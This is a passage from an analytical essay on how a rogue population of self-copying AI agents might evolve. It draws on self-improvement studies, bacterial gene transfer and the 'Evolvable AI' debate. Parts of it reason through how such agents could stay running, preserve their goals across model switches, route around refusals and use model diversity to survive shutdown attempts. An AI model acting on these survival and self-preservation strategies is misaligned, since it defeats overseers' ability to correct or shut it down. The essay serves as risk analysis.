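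In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the records of its failures, proposed an improvement and made it in a copy of its own code. Each new agent attempted 10 coding tasks, and those that did better were tested on larger sets. Any agent that could still edit code joined the archive. The procedure therefore met all three conditions for evolution, even though every agent used the same weights to rewrite its code.

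The final agent solved two and a half times as many problems as the first on SWE-bench, a set of real faults and requests from open-source software. Its improvements were ordinary engineering. It could replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and it made several attempts at a problem before picking the best. The improvements also carried over to other tests. An agent that had evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent.

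Other groups have since built on the method. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate lineages learn from each other. When an agent fails at a task that an agent from another lineage has solved, it studies the record of the successful attempt and adapts the approach to its own code. All the lineages descend from one founder, so the system combines variation that arose within the population.

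Darzi, Balija and He got much smaller gains in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). Their first agent already tested its answers and retried after a failure, and they scored the final agents only on problems not used in the search.

| Study | Model that solved the tasks | Test | First scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
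| Zhang and colleagues | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |
| Darzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, unused problems | 57.4% | 65.2% |
| Darzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Polyglot, unused problems | 22.0% | 28.4% |

The gain probably depends a good deal on how poor the first scaffold was. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple, whereas a rogue agent that began with a mature scaffold such as OpenClaw would already have many of the easy improvements. But the results are too large and too frequent to dismiss. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists another system, SICA, which went from solving 17 per cent to 53 per cent of 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds of editing its own code.

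People made this evolution much easier than it would be in the wild. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and wrote the rules for selecting parents, which the agents could not change. *Hyperagents* (2026) partly lifts this restriction by letting agents rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. A benchmark also gives a clear score soon after each change, whereas a rogue agent might lose its server weeks after a mistake and never learn which change caused the loss.

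This reply is weaker for coding skill than for survival. Coding benchmarks are public, and Zhang and colleagues released their code, so a rogue agent could run the same kind of search if it could afford to. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use. Testing a new way to avoid being shut down would be harder, because a realistic test puts the agent at risk. Some changes don't need a long search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

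A population that descends from a single founder can therefore still have useful variation. Its members can create some by rewriting the code and text around the model, and selection can spread the changes that work. An argument that the population will adapt slowly has to be based on the parts that such rewriting cannot change.

### What every copy still shares

Zhang and colleagues say that their system is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying" model. For example, they took the scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with two other models. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 19.0 per cent with the first scaffold to 59.5 with the evolved one, while OpenAI's o3-mini improved only from 23.0 to 33.0, about a quarter as many points.

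*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues for a more abstract limit. It considers an agent that can change its code, its archive and its rules for editing itself, but not its model, data or feedback. Such an agent can solve only problems that some unchanging program with the same resources could also solve, because that program could in principle simulate the whole series of edits. The limit is very loose because it ignores time and cost, and most of what a rogue population would want to do is well within it.

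Every copy also starts with the same knowledge. An agent can look up a fact and save it, but it has to know that it needs the fact and understand what it finds. If the model regularly misreads a certain kind of error message, an agent can leave a note to warn the other copies, but only about cases that some agent has noticed.

The model's training also gives all the copies similar habits and refusals. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* says that Claude has a fairly limited range of characters whatever the prompt, unless the user is very good at getting around its training. A lineage might find a wording that avoids a particular refusal, and its copies would inherit that wording. But the tendency to refuse would remain in the weights, so the refusals could return when the situation changed.

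A scaffold can only partly protect against a shared weakness. If somebody finds a passage of text that makes the model abandon its task, one lineage might have a scaffold that filters out such text, and selection could then spread the filter. But if a reworded version gets past the filter, the whole population is exposed again. Switching to another model would remove a flaw specific to the first, though Jiang and colleagues also found that different models often give similar answers.

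In 2025, some personas spread by persuading people to run prompts on GPT-4o. *persona self replication experiment* describes how OpenAI trained its models not to support these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and then removed 4o from its chat service. Some users tried to move their personas to other models but generally couldn't get a close match. The prompts are still available, but most of the personas depended on weights that OpenAI controlled.

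## Horizontal gene transfer and the case for the comparison

A bacterial population with a shared weakness can sometimes overcome it without waiting for a helpful mutation, because some cells may pick up a gene that solves the problem from another species. *Fighting microbial drug resistance* points out that this exchange differs from sex because DNA moves only from donor to recipient and the transfer does not depend on reproduction. A bacterium can therefore gain a gene partway through its life and pass it on to all its descendants.

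### Three routes into the cell

In **transformation**, a bacterium takes up loose DNA that other bacteria have released. Only cells in a receptive state, called competent cells, can do this. They then build the fragment into their own genome, as *The Promising Potential of Reverse Vaccinology-Based Next-Generation Vaccine Development over Conventional Vaccines* explains. Biologists believe that the pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, became resistant to penicillin this way. According to *Fighting microbial drug resistance*, it took genes from a naturally resistant species.

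**Conjugation** needs contact between two living cells. The donor has a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from its chromosome. It connects to a neighbour and passes one strand of the plasmid across. Each cell then builds the missing strand, and both end up with a complete plasmid. Many plasmids include the genes for making the connection, so each new recipient can become a donor.

**Transduction** depends on a virus that infects bacteria. While new viruses form inside a cell, one of them may pack a piece of the cell's DNA into its shell by mistake. It then injects that piece into the next cell it reaches.

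*The Complex Relationship between Virulence and Antibiotic Resistance* attributes most acquired antibiotic resistance to horizontal gene transfer. When doctors began to use antibiotics widely in the 1940s and 1950s, biologists expected resistance to build up through successive mutations, and they could easily produce it that way in the laboratory. But *Living Organisms Author Their Read-Write Genomes in Evolution* reports that this process did not explain most of the resistance that appeared in practice.

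Suppose a trait needs three particular mutations, each of which occurs in one cell division in a billion, and none of them helps without the others. The chance that a single division produces all three is (10⁻⁹)³, or 10⁻²⁷. A cell that receives the finished gene through horizontal transfer doesn't need any of these mutations to occur. Transfer has a smaller advantage when each mutation is useful by itself, because selection can then build up the trait one mutation at a time.

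The citrate-eating bacteria in Lenski's experiment, which took about 31,000 generations to appear, provide a comparison. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, mention that people had occasionally found wild *E. coli* with the same ability, on plasmids that presumably came from other species and carried a gene for a working citrate transporter.

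### A resistance gene that moved between species

Colistin is an old antibiotic that doctors reserve for infections resistant to almost everything else. Before 2015, all known resistance to it came from chromosomal mutations. Then, in *Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1*, Yi-Yun Liu, Yang Wang and colleagues described a strain of *E. coli* from a pig in China that had a resistance gene on a plasmid. The gene codes for an enzyme that alters the cell's outer surface so that colistin binds to it less well.

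They mixed the pig strain with *E. coli* that lacked the plasmid, and between one in a thousand and one in ten of the recipients acquired it. Among a million recipients, that would be 1,000 to 100,000 newly resistant cells. For many antibiotics, new mutations make fewer than one cell in a million resistant. The plasmid could also persist in two other species that cause hospital infections. The gene was already widespread. The team found it in *E. coli* from 21 per cent of 804 animals and 1 per cent of 1,322 samples from hospital patients.

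Transfer is this frequent only when cells are crowded together. In the standard model, the number of new carriers per millilitre per hour is γ*DR*, where *D* and *R* are the numbers of donors and recipients per millilitre and γ is a rate that depends on the plasmid and the strains. Measured values of γ differ by many orders of magnitude, but at an illustrative value of 10⁻¹², a millilitre containing 100 million donors and 100 million recipients would produce 10,000 new carriers an hour. With 10,000 of each, it would produce about one new carrier in 10,000 hours, or more than a year.

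### What keeps genes out

A transferred gene must be compatible with its new host. Two plasmids that control their copying in the same way interfere with each other, so a line of cells tends to lose one of them. Many plasmids can copy themselves only in certain species. A gene may also arrive intact but do nothing because the cell doesn't recognise the signal that should switch it on.

The gene also burdens the cell, which uses energy and material to copy it and make its protein. If carriers leave 5 per cent fewer descendants per generation than other cells, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers halves about every 14 generations. The plasmid then survives only if it keeps spreading to new cells or if its gene is useful often enough. In China, colistin-resistant *E. coli* became much rarer in pigs after the government stopped the use of colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed in 2017,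 as expected if the gene is a burden when the drug is absent.

Genes for resistance to several drugs can sit side by side and move as a block, according to *The Complex Relationship between Virulence and Antibiotic Resistance*. Treating a patient with one drug can then favour bacteria that resist others too. Taking up new DNA can also harm bacteria, and LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) calls the process "a double-edged sword".

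Many bacteria have defences against foreign DNA. Restriction enzymes cut up DNA that lacks the chemical marks the cell puts on its own DNA. CRISPR systems store short pieces of DNA from earlier invaders and use them to recognise and cut the same sequences later. These defences protect the cell from viruses, but they can also destroy genes that would have helped it survive.

### The argument of "Evolvable AI"

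In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels use evolutionary biology to examine under what conditions AI systems could evolve by natural selection and how they would then behave. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems compete in an open environment and those that spread best become common. A rogue AI population would be an ecosystem scenario.

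According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, gene transfer is part of the case that AI could evolve faster than organisms do. The article compares AI's use of existing code to two biological shortcuts. Bacteria borrow resistance genes from other lineages, and cancer cells switch on developmental programs already in the body's genome. In both cases, the new ability works immediately.

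An agent could take a version of either shortcut. Using a program already on a rented server, or an ability of the model that no earlier prompt has called on, is closer to what cancer cells do. Downloading a tool from a public repository resembles gene transfer, and only downloading gives the population something its founder lacked.

The argument depends on useful functions already existing in public code and models, which is its easiest premise to accept. The agents at Bau Lab found a ready-made program for encrypted email, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models. Public code and models offer the most for functions that ordinary developers want, such as browsing, payments and managing servers. They probably offer less for functions that only a rogue agent needs, such as getting a blocked account reopened without a human owner.

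The agent must also be able to judge what it lacks. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports the paper's claim that a language model could predict what functions it needs to survive and replicate. Bacteria can't do this, but software agents can to some degree. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine worked out from their failures which features to add. A rogue agent would get less clear feedback than they did, and its copies would share any blind spots the model has.

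Finally, the agent must find the right component and install it, as Bau Lab's agents did with their email program. Coding agents also routinely install software that other people wrote. Adapters are harder to install, since each works only with the base model it was made for.

If these premises hold, a population with one founder could gain useful variation without waiting for it to arise among its own members. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, AI could also inherit traits acquired during use and improve itself by design. In the release, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

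Lo and Zhao model this claim mathematically, although their model does not include downloading. They compare a population that adapts by selection alone, one that adapts by inherited learning, and one in which each individual generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best for further learning. When learning is effective enough, the population that tests variants adapts fastest and the one that relies on selection alone adapts slowest.

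Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation in the model, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log *n*, where *n* is the number of variants. Going from 10 variants to 100 therefore adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

Lo and Zhao also show that if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, agents move towards it, and testing more variants gets them there sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow. A rogue agent that chose tools by their coding benchmark scores could make the same mistake, since a high score would not show that a tool helped it keep its server.

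### How closely the parts match

The table compares the main elements of gene transfer with their nearest counterparts in a rogue AI population.

| In bacteria | In a rogue AI population | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasmid | Tool, written skill or adapter | Close | Each is a separate unit that a parent can pass on or lose |
| Conjugation | One agent sends a tool to another | Close | The donor keeps its copy, and the recipient can pass it on |
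| Transformation | An agent downloads a public file | Loose | Both take up material left by others, but the agent can search for what it wants |
| Transduction | An installed program brings other programs with it | Loose | Both deliver unrequested material, but developers usually bundle programs on purpose |
| Donor cell | Public repository | Loose | A repository serves any number of agents and need not be nearby |
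| Compatibility with the host | File format and, for an adapter, the base model | Close | An incompatible part does nothing or does harm |
| Cost of carrying a gene | Storage, running costs and space in the model's input | Loose | An unused file costs almost nothing |
| Restriction enzymes and CRISPR | Security checks in the scaffold | Loose | Both block foreign material, but an agent may be able to change its own checks |
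| No counterpart | Judging what is missing and testing a part before use | Absent | Bacteria cannot plan what to take up |
| Gene that selection has tested in another organism | Part that people designed for their own purposes | Absent | Nothing need have tested the part for survival without people |

Some of the differences favour the AI. The number of new plasmid carriers depends on how often donors meet recipients, but an agent with an internet connection can reach a repository however many copies of the agent exist. It can also read a tool's description, test the tool on a spare server and delete it if it fails.

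Plasmids and tools also impose different burdens. A bacterium copies its plasmid at every division whether or not it needs the genes. An agent can keep a thousand tools on disk for very little money, but the model can only use tools it has information about. Each tool's description takes up part of the model's input, and a long list makes it harder to choose well. Keeping an index and looking up tools as needed would reduce this burden.

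Compatibility matters more when an agent changes weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) examines this in models that combine their parents' weights or learn from their outputs. It finds that merged specialist language models could outperform every parent. However, training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents, while letting each parent contribute what it did best preserved it.

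Gilestro found that lineages lost the ability to merge when they had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had only drifted apart. If one model has learned to use the number 1 for "safe" and another to use it for "dangerous", averaging their weights could produce a model that uses neither code properly. The finding suggests that two descendants of one founder could still merge after small random changes, but might not after different training.

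Gilestro also reports that models lose variety when they learn repeatedly from their parents' output, much as small populations do through genetic drift. Adding real data counters this loss, as immigration does, and the effect depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the total. If downloaded parts worked like immigrants, a large rogue population would not need proportionately more of them than a small one. That is a guess, since the experiments concerned training data and not tools.

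A designer can also give an agent defences like those of bacteria. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes software that treats tools as plasmids and lets an agent acquire them only once it has reached a set stage of development. Agents can also adopt templates from one another. Each agent keeps a trust score for every other agent, updates it according to whether that agent's earlier templates worked, and rejects templates from agents whose score is too low. A rogue agent could use a similar system to avoid bad parts, but it would reject some good ones too.

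### Boudry's objections

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argued against evolutionary fears about AI before "Evolvable AI" appeared. In "The selfish machine?" (2025), he and Simon Friederich argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and that people have so far bred AI much as they breed domestic animals. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reprints that paper's abstract. Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in an essay, then published a condensed version in *PNAS* in July 2026.

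*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* first objects that people still control AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues present the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem scenario, but Boudry replies that its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody has central control over open-weight models, because many users copy and modify them for their own purposes. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different aims make it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type.

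This objection is strong against the claim that AI already evolves in the wild, but it does not apply to a population that has escaped. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually "go feral", by accident or on purpose, and that they would be very hard to eliminate.

Domestication might still affect how such a population behaved. A reader of the essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many traits people bred into their ancestors and are more likely to lick people than bite them. This is a founder effect. If the founding model is docile, its copies start out docile too. New weights from another source might not have the same restraint.

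Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", an event like the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have domesticated AI throughout its history. He argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

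In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry puts the requirement at millions of rounds of selection instead of thousands. He doesn't derive either number, and the difference would matter a great deal for agents that can copy themselves in minutes. At one generation a day, a thousand generations take less than three years, and a million take more than 2,700 years.

Boudry's last main objection is that computer viruses, the closest thing to feral AI so far, have not won. Some change their own code to avoid detection, but defenders catch up before the viruses infect every computer. He expects feral AI to lead to a similar arms race, in which well-behaved AI helps hunt it down. An AI could win permanently only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

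Malware also provides evidence about borrowing, because its writers have reused one another's code for decades. This has not given them a lasting victory, partly because defenders share code and knowledge too. But people did most of the work of choosing code and fitting it into new malware, so we can infer little from this history about what would happen if malware could do that work itself, at any hour and on many machines.

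### The authors' reply

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue partly from precaution in *Reply to Boudry*. They say regulators should prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, which includes the possible collapse of society. They also argue that breeding can go wrong, because people can test a complex AI only by its behaviour, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

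They address how close the danger is by citing studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that these abilities did not result from evolution, but say the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. They also say Boudry misunderstood the Wuhan comparison. They agree that the virus had already evolved in animals, while AI may be only at the first steps, but their point was that people knew the possible routes to a new disease beforehand and could have restricted them.

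The reply answers one part of Boudry's case, because a system that people have bred can acquire the ability to copy itself before it evolves in the wild. It gives less reason to think that natural selection would then make such a system dangerous. In his second essay, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits, and he doubts that anyone could have listed every route to a pandemic in advance. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

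The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how near the danger is, and neither offers a way to measure it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the original paper and proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, since regulators need to know when a system can evolve enough to justify controls.

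### Could borrowing replace long evolution?

In their reply, Müller and colleagues do not use gene transfer to answer Boudry's point about ages of selection in the wild. Gene transfer suggests an answer, but what follows is inference.

A coronavirus had to evolve its way of entering cells, whereas an agent can install server management software that engineers spent years improving. General skills like this don't have to evolve because people have already designed them. The model itself is a larger example, since its developers trained it to write code and solve problems before it escaped.

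Borrowing may also supply the drive for self-preservation that Boudry says needs long evolution. He acknowledges that people can program such a drive directly. In an agent with identity files, that could be as simple as an instruction to stay running and make copies. If the model follows it reliably, the agent will act to preserve itself without having evolved to do so. The instruction, or something with the same effect, has to come before the agent borrows survival tools, because an agent with no such aim would have little reason to look for them, however many were available.

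This kind of adaptation would be less Darwinian by Boudry and Friederich's standard, because an intelligent agent would direct it. The population could gain abilities quickly without becoming more selfish if its members chose parts to serve some other goal, though selection would still act on the results.

An agent cannot easily borrow evidence that a part works in the agent's own situation. The pneumococcus acquired its penicillin resistance genes from bacteria that already survived penicillin, whereas a public hosting tool is made for customers who have valid accounts and can phone the company when something goes wrong. The tool may fail when the account has no legitimate owner, or when it has to work with other borrowed parts while people try to shut the agent down.

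A rogue population would have to learn some of this by losing members. Written records could make that much faster than it is for bacteria, because agents could share a discovery without waiting for the discoverer's descendants to multiply. A capable rogue population therefore doesn't seem to need a long period of evolution in the wild, but it would probably still need a period of trial and error, and nobody has measured how long that would last.

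## Adding a part or replacing the whole model

A rogue agent that "downloads new weights" could be adding a tool, loading an adapter, running a second model as a helper, or moving its identity files onto a new base model. In the first three cases it keeps its original model, much as a bacterium that takes up a plasmid keeps its genome. In the fourth it replaces that model, and with it nearly everything it runs on.

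### Four ways to use a download

Adding a tool is the change most like gene transfer. Some tools, such as a small model that turns speech into text, have their own weights. The agent sends the tool a recording and reads the result, much as it would use a calculator. The agent's own knowledge, habits and refusals stay the same.

An adapter is as easy to remove as a tool, but it works inside the model, so it can change refusals and aims as well as skills. Its two thin tables can turn one of the base model's tables into any other only if their width, *r*, equals *d*, the width of the full table, so a width of 16 out of 8,192 allows a much narrower range of changes. The nearest biological comparison is a plasmid whose genes switch many of the host's own genes on and off.

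An adapter fits only one base model, so an agent's choice of adapters depends on how many developers have worked with its model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its family trees consists of a base model from IBM and 146 models derived from it. An agent running on an obscure model would have far fewer derived models to borrow from.

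A helper is a second complete model that runs beside the first. The original model might keep control of the agent's plans and pass on only the hardest programming tasks. This arrangement is more like a partnership between species than a transfer of genes. Such partnerships can be loose or tight. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith describes small fish called gobies that share holes in the sand with shrimp. The two species breed separately. A lichen is a much closer partnership between a fungus and algae, and it can spread in fragments that contain both.

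An agent that rents its helper model resembles the goby, because each copy has to arrange its own access to the helper. If every copy carries both weight files, the pair is more like a lichen. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that unrelated partners become a new evolutionary individual only when their reproductive interests align and their offspring inherit both partners. Few agents would meet that standard, but agents that combine models are already common. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, point out that what looks like a single agent is often a group of instances running on several models.

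In the fourth act, the agent uses its identity files with a different model. These files are so much smaller than a large model's weights that the agent keeps only about one part in 20 million of its data, not counting the scaffold. It still has its name, instructions and notes, but its general knowledge, skill and trained habits now come from the new model.

Gene transfer is a poor analogy for replacing the whole model. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem*, which compares AI identity with plant identity, mentions a closer one, grafting, in which a grower joins a branch from one apple tree to the trunk of another. But a grafted branch still bears its own variety of apple, whereas the same identity files may produce quite different behaviour on a different model.

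### Which lineage survives

Whether an agent that replaces its model starts a new lineage depends on which part of the agent an observer traces. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree by weights. The root is a model before any fine-tuning, and each later model has one parent, whose weights it started from. By this definition, an agent that switches from one company's model to another's moves to a different tree. Its identity files, however, are still copied word for word from the first agent's, and its scaffold descends separately from code in a public repository.

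Godfrey-Smith describes a grape with the same kind of mixed ancestry. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier from cuttings for centuries. Each growing tip has three layers of cells, and each layer produces only more of itself. An outer-layer cell in France is therefore more closely related to an outer-layer cell in New Zealand than to the second-layer cell beside it. Similarly, after a change of model, two rogue agents could have closely related notes but unrelated weights. One of them might share its weights with thousands of agents that ordinary customers run outside the population.

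Godfrey-Smith starts from a common-sense account of reproduction in which a new individual appears, particular existing individuals are mainly responsible for it, and it is of the same broad kind as they are. Suppose an agent starts a copy of its files on a new model and continues to run. There are now two agents with the same instructions, and the first caused the second. This fits the account reasonably well, although the parent supplied almost none of the material.

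Biology has similar cases, which Godfrey-Smith calls formal reproduction. A retrovirus such as HIV copies its genetic sequence into a cell's DNA, and the cell then builds new virus particles from its own materials. The parent virus determines the form of its offspring but contributes no matter to them. Retroviruses evolve, so Darwinian evolution doesn't require a parent to pass on physical material.

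If the agent instead shuts down its old model as the new one starts, the number of agents stays the same. This looks more like transformation than reproduction. Godfrey-Smith's borderline case of reproduction is the prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind fold the same way. The prion passes on only its shape, because the other protein already existed. Identity files likewise give a new role to a model that somebody else has already trained.

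In Godfrey-Smith's view, a process that only resembles reproduction is enough for evolution if it meets the three conditions for natural selection. A lineage of identity files could therefore evolve across any number of model changes. But some inherited differences in the files will stop affecting survival after a change. For example, a note about an error that only the old model made would be of no use to the new one.

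*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* applies another of Godfrey-Smith's ideas to AI. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, depends on outside machinery to reproduce. By analogy, a scaffolded agent is roughly a goal that needs outside machinery to be acted on. Identity files fit this description well. If they are the lineage we are tracking, the model is their host, and the fourth act resembles a virus moving to a new host species.

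Kulveit writes that people might use "an individual AI" to mean one conversation, all the conversations on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps a consistent character through updates. The essay suggests that developers could probably recreate a character with "decent fidelity" by fine-tuning a different model on enough data. The evidence for this is mixed, since the persona experiment described earlier worked much less well on Llama than on GPT-4o. A close match matters less for an agent whose files mostly describe a job and how to keep a server running.

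Agents can also work towards the same goal without sharing weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of Claude and GPT taking turns to respond while a developer trains them as a single player. Their weights differ, but they share a conversation and a reward. Members of a rogue population might similarly keep cooperating after some of them switched models, if their files gave them a common goal.

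### Reasons not to hand over

An agent that acts consistently towards a goal judges each option by how well it serves that goal. A more capable model with a different goal would use the agent's servers, money and copies for something else, so handing over to it would usually be a mistake by the agent's own standard. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib makes this argument about AI systems that could build better successors. Salib allows that words such as "goals" and "fears" may be metaphors here, but the argument still holds if the systems only act as if they had them.

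Salib adds in a forum comment, under the name petersalib, that it makes little difference whether the AI builds a separate successor or modifies itself. Either way, the new version might have different goals and would then try to preserve them, so the original could not rely on it to change back.

If the present model would achieve one unit of the agent's goal, and the new model would achieve *k* units if it pursued the same goal and none otherwise, handing over is worth the risk when *pk* is greater than 1, where *p* is the probability that the new model pursues the same goal. For a model three times as effective, *p* must exceed one third. If a model with the wrong goal would also undo one unit of what the agent cares about, *p* must instead exceed one half.

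The argument is weaker for agents whose goals are mostly in their identity files. If an agent's main aim comes from an instruction to keep a certain service running, a new model can read that instruction and follow it. *p* might then be quite high, since developers train models to follow instructions. It would be lower if the new model had stronger training against fraud or unauthorised copying and refused. The argument does not apply to an agent without lasting goals, because it has none to protect.

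An agent that wanted to protect its goals could keep the new model as a helper. In the example with *k* = 3, if *p* is one half, handing over gives an expected 1.5 units. A helper that raised the agent's output to two units would be better, provided the original model could control it. The agent could also retrain the new model on records of its own behaviour before handing over, as Kulveit's suggestion about recreating characters implies. That would raise *p*, but it would cost money and the agent would have to test whether it had worked.

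The calculation also changes when the agent will stop running unless it switches models, for example because its model's provider has begun to refuse its requests. Staying with the old model then gains the agent nothing. Switching is worthwhile if there is any real chance that the new model would pursue the same goal, unless a model with the wrong goal would do enough harm to outweigh that chance.

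Selection could overcome reluctance too. Suppose 99 agents in 100 refuse to change models and one changes because it judges the risk differently or ignores it. If the new model lets that agent's line leave 10 per cent more copies per generation, the line will make up half the population after about 48 generations. Selection would favour the line even though the original goal may be lost. In a population with one founder, though, all the copies inherit the same tendency to accept or refuse, so there may be no exception for selection to favour.

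Salib said on a Lawfare podcast that self-improvement would be less dangerous than the standard account suggests if AI systems could recognise its risks before they could carry it out. Rogue agents may well be able to improve themselves before they can recognise the risks. Training a better successor is hard, but an agent that rents its model may be able to switch to another by changing a line in a settings file, without understanding how the change might affect its goals.

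### Improvement without variation

In a population of 1,000 copies of one agent, every copy starts with the founder's model. The diversity index is 1 minus the sum of each type's squared share. If types are defined by base model alone, the index starts at 1 − 1² = 0.

If all 1,000 copies move to the same better model, they all improve and the index is still 0. If half of them move, it rises to 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If the copies spread evenly over five models, it reaches 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8. The population's average ability might be lower in the last case than in the first, because some copies would use the second-best or fifth-best model, but selection would have much more variation to act on.

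A download shared by the whole population therefore acts as a second founding. All the weights in the population again come from one model, however many models were available and however many agents took part in the search. Every agent gets the new model's strengths and flaws. The second founding is less complete than one in biology, because agents that keep their identity files also keep the differences in their notes. Some of those notes may be less useful with the new model, as an evolved scaffold was when Zhang and colleagues moved it to o3-mini.

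A population that gradually switches models gains diversity only temporarily. When a share *x* has moved to the new model, the index is 2*x*(1 − *x*). It is 0.18 when a tenth have moved, peaks at 0.5 when half have, and returns to 0 when all have. Selection can have the same effect as a joint decision. If users of the new model leave 10 per cent more copies per generation, their share will grow from half to 99 per cent in about 48 generations, and the index will fall to about 0.02.

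Copies of one model may also make similar choices when they search separately, because they would probably read the same rankings and weigh price against quality in much the same way. In Özkan's simulated election, 88 per cent chose one party. If the same share of rogue copies picked one download, the index could not exceed 0.23, even if all the others picked different ones. Nobody has tested how agents choose new models for themselves, so this figure only illustrates how far a shared preference could reduce variety.

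The same reasoning applies to helpers and adapters. If every agent adds the same one, the population gains abilities but no variety. Variety increases if different lineages add different ones and pass them on.

Variety matters most when something threatens the whole population. Suppose defenders try an attack that has a 20 per cent chance of working on any given model. If all the copies use one model, there is a 20 per cent chance of losing them all. With two models that fail independently, the chance is 0.2², or 4 per cent, and with five it is about 0.03 per cent. The average loss is a fifth of the population in every case, so using several models reduces only the chance of losing every copy at once. That chance falls by less if the models tend to fail together.

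### How different other models are

Studies of language models' mistakes suggest that they don't. Researchers often measure this with an error correlation, which is 1 if two models miss exactly the same questions and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both models are wrong as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

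where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method of doing so, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

With those figures, the chance of losing both models in the attack example rises from 4 per cent to 9.8 per cent if they come from the same family and 8.2 per cent if they come from different families. A second model would still halve the danger, but choosing it from another family would add little. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

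A similar correction works for the diversity index. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent voters a panel of *k* models is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average error correlation between pairs. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, adding more models could never bring the figure above 2.6.

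An evenly divided population of *n* unrelated types has an index of 1 − 1/*n*. Replacing the number of models with Kohli's *n* gives a corrected index equal to the ordinary index multiplied by 1 − φ. Five models with a correlation of 0.39 count as 1.95 unrelated ones, so the index falls from 0.8 to 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 for two unrelated models in equal shares.

Other studies give a wide range of correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models on a mix of school mathematics, science and general knowledge. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers small models that made rough numerical estimates, with correlations between different models of 0.37 to 0.60 depending on the setting. The table uses 0.59.

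| Study | Correlation between different models | Index, half on a new model (uncorrected 0.5) | Index, five models evenly (uncorrected 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, across families | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Kohli, all pairs | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Chen, across families | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
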